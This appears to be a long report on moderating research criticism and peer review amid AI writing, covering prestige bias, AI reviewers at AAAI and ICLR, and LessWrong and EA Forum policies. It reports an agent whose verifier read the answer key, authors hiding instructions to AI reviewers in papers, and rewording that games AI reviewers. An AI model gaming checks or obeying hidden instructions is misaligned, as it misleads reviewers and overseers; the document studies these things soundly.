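Reputation can help moderators decide what to read first, but it can also bias their judgement of what they read. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this bias for paper authors. "Open" here means that reviewers can see who wrote a paper, not that the public can read the reviews.

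ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers, but it allows authors to post preprints, which reviewers can find. Zhao and colleagues therefore divided more than 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026 by when they appeared on arXiv. They treated papers posted before reviewing began as open, treated papers posted only after the decisions, or never, as blind, and excluded those posted in between. They then sorted the authors' institutions into ten tiers, mainly using a university ranking, and measured how much the average score rose with each tier.

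| How they ranked a paper's authors | Rise per tier, blind | Rise per tier, open | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author's institution | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.306 |
| Highest-ranked author's institution | 0.057 | 0.072 | 0.041 |
| Average of all authors' institutions | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.008 |

Scores rise with prestige even in the blind group, perhaps because authors at leading institutions write better papers. The extra rise in the open group may come from seeing the authors' names. That extra rise is 0.021 points per tier, or about 0.19 points between the bottom tier and the top, on a scale from 0 to 10, when prestige is averaged across all authors. It is about 0.06 points when only the first author is counted, and that could easily be chance. The effect was largest for papers near the borderline for acceptance, where a small change in score can alter the decision.

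Zhao and colleagues call their estimate an upper bound because authors who post preprints early tend to come from more prestigious institutions and may differ in other ways. That claim is too strong, because many reviewers probably never looked for the preprint, and the effect could be larger if every reviewer saw the names.

To separate reputation from quality, Zhao and colleagues had five LLMs rate 600 of the submissions. Each model rated each paper four times, once without author information and once each with the author described as a little-known, mid-career or famous researcher. Four of the five models scored papers 0.2 to 0.6 points higher with the famous author than with the little-known one. Giving the models the main text instead of only the abstract and introduction didn't remove the gap.

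This is good evidence of bias in those LLMs, but it doesn't show how large the bias is in people. The prompt also put the famous author's "over 100,000 citations" right beside the title, where it was hard to miss. Given this bias, a reviewer who asks an LLM to assess a paper should still leave out the authors' names.

A high karma score next to a comment could plausibly influence readers in the same way, although nobody in this study rated critics. Forums can reduce the risk by hiding names and karma until a reader has voted. They can still use karma internally, for example to decide which comments a moderator should check first.

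### Credit for reviewing

Reviewing takes time and earns little recognition, so some platforms add reviews to a person's public record. This encourages careful reviewers but also gives others a reason to produce reviews in bulk, much as publication credit gives letter mills a reason to write letters. PREreview has decided to keep AI-supported reviews off ORCID records, but this removes the reward only for people who declare their AI use.

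The way a forum scores reviewers can determine which ones get more weight. Suppose one reviewer writes ten reviews a year, of which six make a criticism that the paper's authors confirm and one makes a serious mistake. Another uses an LLM to write 200, of which 40 make a confirmed criticism and 60 make a serious mistake. The second reviewer scores higher if the forum counts reviews (200 to 10) or confirmed criticisms (40 to 6). If it also subtracts the mistakes, as X does in its hit rate, the first reviewer scores 5 and the second scores −20.

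Subtracting points for mistakes can encourage people to choose easy targets. The Community Writer uses a model to pick posts on which a note is likely to succeed. Similarly, a reviewer who wants a good score could look for mislabelled graphs and avoid difficult proofs. A forum could give more credit for finding serious errors, but someone would have to judge how serious each error was.

A simpler option is to cap the credit each reviewer can earn. If a forum gives credit for at most 12 reviews a year, someone who generates 200 gets no more credit than someone who writes 12. Few careful reviewers would lose much, and people who criticise papers for reasons other than credit could carry on as before.

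## Checking the criticism instead of its author

A reviewer with an excellent record can misread a paper, and a newcomer with a chatbot can find a real error in it. Some people who answered ICML's survey therefore wanted organisers to judge reviews on their merits and ignore the tools used to write them. On this view, the critic's standing shouldn't matter either, since a correct counterexample refutes a theorem no matter who found it.

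Judging a criticism by its content takes expert time that forums lack. Names, labels and past records are popular because they are quicker to check than arguments. To rely on them less, a forum has to make arguments quicker to check, which it can do by asking more of critics before anyone has to reply.

### What a critic should supply

A quotation is the easiest thing to ask critics for. They copy the sentence, equation or table entry they object to, and a program searches the paper for it. The search takes seconds and will find no match if an LLM invented the quotation. Critics who object that the paper leaves something out have nothing to quote, so they should list the sections and appendices where they looked.

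Critics should also state any assumption they make about the study. If the critic in the earlier example had written in the first line, "I assume the two models faced different test questions," the authors could have corrected the error in a few minutes without working through the algebra.

The strictest requirement is a check that others can repeat, such as a recalculation from a table in the paper, a counterexample, or a short script that runs on the paper's published data.

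An LLM can meet all these requirements in the five minutes it needs to write the critique. The requirements still help because they make a bad critique quicker to reject. Suppose authors receive 20 critiques that would each take four hours to answer. A search shows that five quote passages the paper doesn't contain. Another seven rest on false assumptions, which the authors can correct in ten minutes each. The remaining eight still take four hours each, so the authors spend about 33 hours instead of 80.

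Some good critics can't meet the requirements. A technician who saw a colleague discard measurements may have no document to show, and a reader who thinks a paper's central concept is confused can't show that with a script. A forum could let people post such comments as questions or opinions, and tell readers not to count a lack of reply against the authors. The technician should go to an editor or the university, since either can ask for the laboratory's records.

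### Limiting how much one account can ask for

arXiv limits how many papers an author may submit in a month. For criticism, it may work better to limit how many critiques an account can have open at once. If the limit is two and a moderator takes two weeks to close a critique, one account can post about four a month. A critic with ten real findings would have to start with the most serious. The forum could raise the limit for people whose earlier criticisms turned out to be right.

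On MoltJournal, an experimental preprint server for AI agents, agents must earn the credits they need to publish by writing reviews that an editor judges adequate, according to *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science (Torres, 2026). A research forum could similarly ask critics to check one pending critique for each one they post. Someone would still have to judge whether those checks were adequate.

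A per-account posting limit doesn't help when 50 people each post the same objection once. The forum should merge these posts into one entry, so that the authors answer once and readers see a single objection. Conferences have a similar problem with papers. In November 2025, ICLR said that some authors might have submitted several slightly different versions of one paper without acknowledging it, and that it was preparing severe penalties.

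### Who should look first

A critic who wants to submit a Matters Arising comment to *Nature* must first write to the original paper's authors. An editor then screens the comment. If it passes, *Nature* sends it to the authors for a formal response, so they may have to deal with the same objection twice. Maier points out that a published exchange stays linked to the original paper.

Suppose ten critics contact a paper's authors, and each objection takes four hours to answer. The authors spend 40 hours before an editor has read anything. If an editor instead read all ten objections first, at 20 minutes each, and rejected seven, the editor would spend 3 hours 20 minutes and the authors 12 hours. *Nature*'s order has one advantage. Some critics will drop an objection once the authors have explained the mistake, so the editor never has to read it.

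BMC Agriculture's *Matters Arising* only "strongly encourages" critics to contact the authors first. abcd.care's *Letters to the Editor* (2025) tells letter writers to send the journal an enquiry before formally submitting.

A forum could combine the two approaches by letting a critic ask the authors one factual question, such as whether both models answered the same test questions, and sending the full critique to a moderator. The authors could then clear up a simple misunderstanding, and would need to do more only if the moderator decided the critique deserved an answer.

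Somebody has to do this screening, and forums are already short of moderators. It is natural to ask whether an AI could do it.

### AI as an official, labelled reviewer

The largest trial of AI reviewing was at AAAI-26, a major AI conference, in autumn 2025. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human ones. The system examined each paper in five stages, including checks of its evaluation and the correctness of its mathematics, and could run code and search the web. It then criticised and revised its own draft. It gave no scores and replaced no human reviewers. Producing all the reviews took less than a day, and OpenAI paid the cost of less than $1 per paper.

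Authors, reviewers and chairs returned 5,834 survey responses, about 2,000 of them on AI reviews and the rest on human ones. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage (0.67 points) was in identifying technical errors. But they thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues, contain technical errors and include wrong or unhelpful suggestions. About 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. The survey was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

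Among reviewers and chairs, 47% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a person would have struggled to find, and 49% that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper.

Biswas and colleagues also had an LLM plant 783 errors in published papers, one at a time. The AAAI system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for an LLM that received a single instruction to review the paper. The system found 76% of the errors concerning correctness but only 45% of those concerning significance. The test counts only the planted errors that a review mentions, so it can't show how many mistaken objections the reviews also contained. If every AI review at AAAI contained one mistaken objection and the paper's authors spent 15 minutes on it, authors would lose about 5,700 hours in total.

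ICLR had tried a more modest use of AI the year before. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which an LLM system commented privately on human reviews and the reviewers decided how to respond. The system looked for vague criticisms, questions already answered in the submission, and unprofessional remarks. The researchers randomly selected about half of ICLR 2025's 44,831 reviews for feedback, and 18,946 received it.

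Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. That comparison leaves out about 3,500 reviews that the researchers chose for feedback but that got none, mostly because they didn't need it. Even if nobody revised those, the rate for all the chosen reviews would be 22.4%, so the feedback clearly had an effect.

The evidence on quality is narrower. Two AI researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised one 89% of the time. But the reviewers had adopted most of the feedback in all 100 cases, so the figure doesn't apply to the average review. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review chosen for feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Authors' replies were 6% longer when the reviewer had been in the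 feedback group. Thakkar and colleagues count this as greater engagement, although longer replies are also more work for authors.

The system rarely told reviewers they had misunderstood a paper, because it had to be certain of the mistake and quote the passage that proved it. These corrections sometimes had mixed results. One reviewer asked how a method performed on the language model Llama. The system replied that the paper seemed to report results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. This spared the authors a careless question but left them with a request for a new experiment.

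Newer models may write better reviews than most people. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with unusually good ones by well-paid experts, and the AI reviews were better on every measure they could construct. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that former journal editors who didn't know which reviews were which preferred the AI ones in the large majority of cases. King and Worthington also cite two smaller comparisons with opposite results. Human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT about 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, but two editors at a cardiology journal rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher than human ones on five of seven criteria.

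An editor's preference for a review is some evidence of its quality, but editors usually don't repeat the analysis behind the reviews they read. Someone has to test AI criticisms to find out how often they are right.

### Reading the text and running the code

An experiment published on 19 November 2026 took this approach with AI agents. Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues describe it in *A Society of AI Scientists*, which Maier (2026) summarises in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. Most of the studies were experiments on fairly small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code.

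In the last week, one laboratory's agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Its referees read only the text of the papers. In one test, they found the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those mentioned the limitation. The referees were therefore almost as likely to object when the authors had fixed the problem as when they hadn't, so the editor could learn very little from an objection.

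Checking the code gave much clearer answers. When the referees stopped for lack of credit, the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes, it found serious mismatches between the code and the claims in all three. In one, the program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. Another agent then audited its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the paper. Without the leaked answers, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%.

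A guest editor also turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. Nobody could have told which major criticisms would do so just by reading them. The referees' labels were also unreliable, since a forum that ignored minor criticisms would have missed almost a quarter of those that overturned a main conclusion.

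These results support asking critics for a script, with some reservations. A script can test the wrong thing, so someone has to check it against the objection. The agents' studies also came with code and data, while many human papers don't. And the agents were worst at interpreting null results, which running code doesn't fix. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant result, 68% treated this as proof that there was no effect.

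### AI as the filter

A forum could have an AI read every critique and pass on only the good ones. This is appealing because checking AI output takes people time and AI reviews are very cheap. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output. The 23,652 AI reviews in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cost 5.8 cents each on average.

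Most of the evidence on whether this would work comes from AI systems that judged papers, so it applies to comments only indirectly. One concern is that the same system may give different answers on different days. Voss (2026) reports in *56.5% Score Drift* that a team led by Zongrui Yang at the University of Auckland tested this by having each model review 200 ICLR papers ten times under identical conditions. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers, and two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30%. A model's ten scores stayed within one point of each other for at least 91.5% of papers.

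Voss thinks this fails the most basic requirement for a reviewer, which seems too harsh because ten identical scores in a row is a demanding test. If a model is equally likely to give its usual score on every run, that likelihood must be about 94% for it to get ten in a row 56.5% of the time. People disagree far more. *DeepInstructor* (2026) compared 112,001 pairs of ICLR reviewers of the same paper and found that only 33.9% of pairs gave the same score, while almost 20% differed by four points or more. However, this measures disagreement between different people, and nobody asked the same person to review a paper ten times.

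Small variations still matter if authors or critics can try again. Someone with a 30% chance of getting past a filter on each attempt has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. A forum that uses an AI filter should therefore limit resubmissions.

A filter can give consistent ratings and still be wrong. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, a reviewing model called Jev gave the same rating twice for about 95% of papers, but it rated 99% of them as at least a weak accept. ICLR 2026 accepted 27.4% of submissions. Averaging several ratings doesn't fix this. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) measured how well an LLM's ratings matched papers' real outcomes, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. With a fixed pass mark of 6, agreement was about 0.05 both for one rating and for the average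 of five. Moving the pass mark so that the LLM rejected a realistic share of papers raised agreement for a single rating to 0.29. A forum should therefore set its pass mark using critiques whose quality it already knows.

Other models are too severe. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026), four LLMs reviewed 200 articles already published in leading journals such as *Nature* and *Cell*. Three-quarters of the reviews recommended major revision or rejection, but the share ranged from 17.5% for one model to 100% for another. Published papers contain mistakes, so some of this severity may be justified. However, a model that gives every paper the same verdict is useless as a filter. When one flaw was planted in each paper, the models found between 17% and 60.5% of the planted flaws. If a forum discarded every criticism that its AI hadn't also raised, it would lose about 40%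 of the sound ones even with the best of these models. It would probably do better to show the AI each criticism and ask whether it is right, because confirming a flaw is easier than finding it.

Using several models helps less than one might expect. Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, tested eight LLMs from different companies on 1,404 conference submissions. Together, the eight scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would, and they missed 33 to 47% of the weaknesses that people had raised. The reason is that the models tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of n equally good reviewers have a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as that of

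n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent reviewers. With r = 0.3, eight reviewers are worth 2.6 independent ones, and a hundred are worth only 3.3.

After discussion, the models' scores moved closer together but no closer to the human scores, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026). In a separate test, nine AI systems made the final decision on each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human reviews. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including a more varied choice of models, but none both restored independent judgement and improved the scores. They used human reviewers' opinions as the standard, so an AI that found a real flaw everyone else had missed would get no credit.

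People can also learn to game a filter. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (June 2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues reworded only the abstracts of 80 rejected conference papers, about 3.5% of the text. AI reviewers then rated about 38% of the papers significantly higher, by an average of 1.31 points out of 10 with one reviewing model and 0.88 with another. The researchers counted the best of three kinds of rewording, so up to 15% of papers could have passed their test by chance, but that still leaves a large real effect. The rewording often worked on models other than the one it was designed for, so keeping the choice of model secret offers limited protection.

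Torres cites Retraction Watch reports that some authors have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, sometimes inside published figures.

A critic could presumably reword a critique to get past a filter in the same way. An AI is safer in jobs where a person can quickly confirm its answer, such as finding a quoted passage, running a script, grouping similar objections, or pointing to the page where the paper already answers a question. A moderator can also use the AI's ranking to decide what to read first, but should check a random sample of the lowest-ranked critiques. The share of sound critiques in that sample shows roughly how much good criticism the AI is ranking too low.

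### Which claims are cheap to check

Fields differ in how much of a dispute a quick check can settle, but all have some claims that are easy to check and some that are not.

| What the critic claims | Quickest check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A reference doesn't exist or doesn't support the text | Look it up | Whether the text is true anyway |
| A number doesn't follow from the paper's data | Recalculate it | Whether the data are right |
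| The code doesn't do what the paper describes | Run it | Whether this code produced the published results |
| A proof contains a mistake | Run a proof checker, if a formal version exists | Whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper |
| An experiment or trial went wrong | Ask the authors for records | Whether the records are complete |
| The authors draw the wrong conclusion | None | Most of the dispute |

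Mathematics has the most powerful check. If a proof exists in a formal language, a computer can verify every step, so nobody needs to investigate a chatbot's claim that one of them fails. The check is valid even if no person understands the proof. Torres describes a project in which mathematicians are trying to extract a readable argument from the machine-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. But a proof checker can't verify that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Torres also reports a gap between the formal proof in an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication and the theorem it states. Critics of such work should concentrate on the formal statement, which is much shorter than the proof.

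In machine learning, running the code is easy for experiments on small models, like most of those in the 936-agent study, but practically impossible for a result that depends on months of training at a large company. Even quick checks need some human attention, as ICLR found with its reference checker.

Medicine has fewer easy checks. The malaria trial by Chaccour and colleagues that attracted the suspicious letter covered 84 groups of communities in coastal Kenya, with 28,932 eligible participants, so nobody can repeat it to settle a disagreement. But the letter also misrepresented earlier papers, and any editor could have discovered this by reading them. An editor with an hour to spend on a letter should therefore start with its references, and reject it if they don't support its main point.

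Disputes about interpretation have no such starting point. A critic may accept every number in a paper and still argue that a test doesn't measure what the authors think it does. The AI systems also did worst on questions of this kind, both when judging significance at AAAI and when drawing conclusions from the agents' own experiments. A forum can ask the critic what evidence would change their mind, which at least shows whether another experiment could help. If it couldn't, an expert has to read both arguments, and the forum can save time only by limiting how many such disputes it takes on.

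## What the measures cost alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and to find out when they don't. It includes experiments on today's models and arguments about systems nobody has built yet.

Alignment researchers publish mainly on arXiv, company blogs and three connected forums. LessWrong hosts long arguments, early results and the comments on them. The Alignment Forum, run by the same team, is narrower, and its posts also appear on LessWrong. The EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement, has more on strategy, policy and funding.

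One study can appear in several of these places. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tested whether AI models can judge safety research proposals, appeared as a blog post, a paper and a LessWrong post. The paper's references give an idea of what the field reads. Of the 38 entries, 23 are arXiv papers, 11 are blog posts, web pages and the like, one is a LessWrong post, and only three are journal articles, all about collecting people's judgements rather than about AI. A rule that keeps good work off arXiv or a forum therefore harms this field more than it would harm medicine, where journals would still publish the work.

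### LessWrong's rules from 2025 to 2026

In March 2025, LessWrong adopted a policy on AI writing because more and more of its posts and comments looked AI-written. Authors could use an LLM as an assistant if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the result. As a rough guideline, they were to spend at least a minute on every 50 words. That is at least 40 minutes for a 2,000-word post, enough to read it several times and edit it heavily. They also had to leave out anything they hadn't verified and avoid "the stereotypical writing style of an AI assistant." Unedited AI text could go in a labelled, collapsed section. A later note barred first-time writers from using any AI text.

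Moderators can see an author's style but not how many minutes the author spent. When LessWrong replaced the policy in March 2026, it admitted that the style rule had amounted to a ban on LLM use. The moderators had enforced it fairly consistently against new users and "very inconsistently" against existing ones.

The 2026 rules classify text by who produced the wording. "LLM output" includes anything an LLM wrote, even if a person then edited it, and anything a person wrote that an LLM then substantially revised. It doesn't include light edits, code, or facts and arguments that a person found with an LLM's help and wrote up alone. Authors must put LLM output in a marked block that names the model. A detector scores the rest of the post, and the site automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold. Automatic rejection now also applies to established members, who used to be exempt,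 and the moderators said they would lower the threshold too.

Labelling LLM text doesn't help newcomers much. LessWrong treats a first post rather like a job application, and says it is unlikely to approve one made up largely of LLM blocks.

Readers and moderators also disagreed about how the blocks should look. LessWrong set them in a slightly different font, with a small marker at each end. This was so subtle that several readers missed the block in the announcement or thought it covered only one paragraph. Another reader pointed out that the block disappears in a feed reader. A moderator replied that the subtlety was deliberate, because curious readers can still find out where a passage came from, and an obtrusive block would discourage authors from using it.

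The 2025 rules for AI agents still apply. An agent may write with a person who puts substantial effort into the text and vouches for it, but the main author must be an existing human account. The one exception is that an agent may post alone if it has information that isn't widely known and has concluded, after careful thought, that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects, even if someone wants it kept secret. Most research forums would rarely need this exception, but people who study AI safety might badly want to hear from a model that knows about a danger its developer is hiding.

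### The argument that LLM text is not testimony

The moderators based the 2026 policy partly on *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay by the LessWrong member TsviBT. Its central argument has four steps:

1. People who read each other's words mainly want access to the thinking behind them.
2. As of 2025, LLM text has no such thinking behind it.
3. LLM text therefore can't do the job that a person's text does.
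4. So people shouldn't share LLM text as if someone had written it.

TsviBT argues that a person who asserts something stakes some reputation on it. Others can track how often that person is right, ask follow-up questions and find out where a claim came from. Suppose David wants to exclude Alice from a group because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both rely on Eve, David has one witness instead of two, and he can discover this only by asking them. Readers face the same problem when eight people post an objection that each got from the same chatbot.

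TsviBT also argues against posting LLM text. If the text contains something surprising, authors who haven't investigated it don't know enough to post it, and authors who have could write something better themselves. If it contains nothing surprising, there is little reason to post it. The claim that authors who have investigated could write something better is too strong for someone who investigates well but writes slowly or in a second language.

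The moderators say the norm is justified because posters may be unable to explain or defend words that someone or something else produced. The norm doesn't depend on the claim that no thinking lies behind LLM text, which is disputed and may become less plausible as models improve.

The argument is weaker when readers don't need to trust the author. If a computer has checked a proof, it doesn't matter who wrote it. But a statement such as "this result surprised me" or "this technique felt fragile when I tried it" is useful only if the author had that experience. Alignment researchers rely on many such judgements, since they often can't test a claim about future systems. A moderator gave similar examples and said that once an LLM has made up such experiences, editing usually can't turn them into real testimony.

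TsviBT accepts that the objection weakens as a person changes more of the LLM's text. A forum still has to decide how much change is enough, and a prominent author challenged the new rules on this point.

### Neel Nanda's objection

Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies what happens inside AI models. In the comments on LessWrong's announcement, he said that he often dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Gemini with samples of his earlier writing and instructions to preserve his voice, and then edits the result.

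Nanda listed four widely read posts written with substantial LLM help, including one on a "pragmatic vision" for his field. As he read the policy, he would have had to label all four as LLM content. He thought this would have been "pretty destructive," because he expected readers to take the label to mean that a post wasn't worth their time. He said that in practice he would have broken the rule or published on a personal blog. He suggested letting authors choose from a range of labels, or declare that they stand behind a text as fully as if they had written every word.

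The moderators replied that all four posts were fine. Their detector gave each one a score of 0.0, and the posts didn't read like AI text. One moderator hadn't considered dictation when thinking about the policy, and said that a lightly edited transcript doesn't need a block. But the moderators rejected letting authors judge for themselves. In their experience, people are surprisingly bad at telling whether they really endorse what an LLM wrote for them, even members with high karma. An author who isn't sure can ask the moderators before publishing.

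That settled Nanda's case, but the written rule still differs from the one the moderators apply. Under the written rule, a heavily LLM-edited post belongs in a block. In practice, it can go without one if it reads like a person's writing, gets a low detector score and says what the author means. Established authors can learn this by asking. A newcomer who follows the written rule literally may put a decent first post in a block and have it rejected, while a less careful newcomer may have a similar post accepted without one.

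After reading the LessWrong moderators' notes on rejected posts, one new member worried that detectors flag the orderly, well-formed prose the site wants. Two detectors had wrongly rated three of the member's papers as probably AI-written. This objection is weaker against Pangram, the detector the moderators seem to use, because it rarely makes this mistake with unaided writing. Another author, whose post the moderators had questioned, thought it unfair to call a text "LLM writing" when an LLM had only edited it, and asked what the policy was. Another member predicted that scrupulous people would give up useful help while others kept using it. This is plausible, since ICML's survey found widespread rule-breaking under its ban, although automatic rejection should catch more people than ICML's hidden instructions did.

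### The EA Forum's automatic labels

The EA Forum first relied on authors to disclose substantial AI writing at the top of a post. It replaced this rule on 3 July 2026 because authors were getting it wrong (EA Forum, 2026). Some who had used AI only for research, or not at all, added unnecessary disclosures. One reader thought the forum's default warning box was scaring people into declaring every use. Some low-effort AI posts opened with a statement that the author had substantially edited the text and endorsed it. Readers who trusted the disclosures could therefore have skipped careful posts in favor of careless ones.

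The forum now runs Pangram on each new post and either leaves the post unlabeled or marks it as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. Moderators had already been using Pangram to decide whether authors needed to disclose, and found it "remarkably accurate," though they don't describe a test. They chose broad bands so that the labels don't depend on exact scores, and set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text get no label. Authors who disagree can write to the moderators or report their own post.

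The EA Forum describes its approach as a middle way between banning AI text and leaving everything to votes. Votes alone work badly because some AI posts look substantial, and readers have already spent time on them before noticing that they contain only a few bullet points' worth of ideas. Wrongly labeling a post on the Forum does less damage than wrongly rejecting one on LessWrong, since anyone can still read the labeled post and judge it.

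Authors can save a draft to see which label it will get. This lets honest authors question a wrong label before anyone else sees it, but it also lets someone keep rewording an AI-written post until the label disappears. The forum could reduce that risk by limiting how often an author can rescan the same draft.

Automatic labels also omit information that a good disclosure includes. The forum still recommends that people who write English as a second language let an LLM redraft a post, if they say so at the top. They can explain there that the ideas are their own, but a "mostly AI-written" label may put readers off before they read this.

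### Reported costs and likely ones

The two forums' discussions document some costs of these measures. Others are plausible for this field, but nobody has counted them.

| Measure | What people have reported | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | No cases on these forums, where pseudonyms are common | Critics inside AI companies would stop posting |
| arXiv's entry rules | Difficulty finding endorsers, though not specifically in alignment | Conceptual work appears late or never |
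| Detectors and AI labels | Authors who dictate didn't know whether they could post | Newcomers and second-language writers give up |
| Reputation | Members feared downvotes or a pile-on | Some sound criticism never appears |
| Checking content | Experts often disagreed about safety proposals | Moderators would find critiques of such work just as hard to judge |

**Identity checks.** Alignment researchers often publish under a partial name or a pseudonym. The paper on TASTE cites *TastyBench*, a forum study of whether LLMs can predict how quickly papers will gather citations, and lists two of that study's three authors only as Yilin and yix. A forum that required full names and institutional addresses might have lost this study and would certainly lose some others like it.

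People who work for an AI company and doubt its safety plans have a stronger reason to hide their names. The field is so small that even a verified affiliation could narrow the possible authors to a handful. With personhood credentials, the forum would not need to collect names. It should still use one lasting pseudonym per person, not a new one for each paper, because TsviBT's argument requires a reputation that readers can track.

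**Endorsement and position papers.** arXiv's endorsement rule makes it harder for people without contacts to submit papers, and many contributors to alignment research come from outside universities. A second rule affects the review articles and position papers they write. On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced that its computer science section would accept these only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Review by a workshop usually isn't enough. arXiv explained that LLMs had made papers without new research results especially quick to write. arXiv had never officially accepted either type, but moderators used to let good ones in at their discretion.

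The measures shouldn't affect experimental alignment papers, but they may affect conceptual ones. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, which appeared on arXiv in 2022, is a long argument about future systems and contains no experiments. Baig and colleagues cite it as an example of safety research that nobody can check against known answers. If someone submitted a similar report today, a moderator could reasonably call it a position paper and ask for proof of peer review.

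The rule also makes mistakes at other venues more harmful. The position-paper track at NeurIPS is an obvious place to seek that peer review, but in 2026 it rejected some papers for their detector scores. If the detector wrongly flagged a paper there, its author would now lose a route onto arXiv as well. The author could still post the argument on the Alignment Forum, where specialists would find it, but fewer researchers from other fields would see it.

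No one has counted the alignment papers that arXiv has turned away under this rule. The benefit is clearer, because moderators no longer have to judge hundreds of arguments that took minutes to generate.

**Detectors.** Another author who, like Nanda, worried about dictation was two-thirds of the way through a long series of posts written with a similar method, and said it would be very sad to have to put it all in an LLM block. The moderators' answer to Nanda suggests that this author could publish normally. The reported harm is therefore uncertainty and some time spent asking, rather than the loss of good posts.

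Suppose established members publish 300 posts a month and use an LLM to polish 60 of them. At Pangram's error rate of about 3% on polished text, LessWrong would wrongly reject about two of those 60. That is tolerable if moderators quickly restore them. LessWrong's actual error rate could be higher, because its moderators choose their own threshold.

Translating a post with an LLM is riskier for the author than dictating one. LessWrong's rules don't mention translation, but the LLM chooses every word of the translated text, so the author would probably have to put it in an LLM content block. This would make a newcomer's post unlikely to be approved, even if all the ideas were original. A forum could avoid this by accepting the original-language draft as evidence that the author wrote it, and publishing it beside the translation.

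LessWrong's decision to apply automatic rejection to established members is one of its better changes, because members with a good record could previously post the same kind of writing that got newcomers rejected. Karma still affects which criticism people see and how willing they are to offer it. One member who called the LLM rules too restrictive opened with "taking the risk of being downvoted to oblivion," and thought that others had downvoted an earlier dissenter too harshly.

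A dispute over a post on solar storms shows how this can affect a correct objection. LessWrong had promoted the post, whose author had used LLMs for research. The first person to question its accuracy later said they had hesitated because they feared being wrong and setting off a pile-on. A moderator defended the decision to promote the post and said people had convinced themselves of major errors "for basically no good reason." But another member had shown the post to an expert, who judged its plasma physics "mostly wrong." After seeing this, the moderator tentatively agreed that the post contained more errors than they would have wanted, but still thought its main point was sound.

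In this case the critic spoke up anyway. People who stay silent leave no record, so we can't tell from this dispute how often fear suppresses good criticism. Newcomers are affected most, since they already have to prove themselves because anyone can easily create a new account name. Ranking comments by whether people on opposing sides agree on them might not help either. Most people on an AI safety forum already think advanced AI is dangerous, so there may be too few voters on the other side.

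The solar-storms post also shows a limit of rules about wording. LessWrong lets authors use facts an LLM found if they write them up themselves, so a post can comply with the rules and still be full of an LLM's mistakes.

### Why content is hard to check here

Some claims in alignment research are easy to check. In a comment on *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, a reader pointed out that one figure showed Claude Haiku 4.5 as having memorised a particular paper. The model came out in October 2025 and the paper in December, so anyone can verify the objection by looking up the two dates.

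Benchmarks make some larger claims checkable too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known failures, such as deception. The best of these methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. A sceptic with enough computing power could rerun the benchmarks. But in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) points out that people still have to decide which scores are worth improving, and that some questions, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, are hard to turn into a score.

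The TASTE study measured how well people and AI models make this harder kind of judgement. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions, then recruited ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience. For each question, four of the researchers scored three proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

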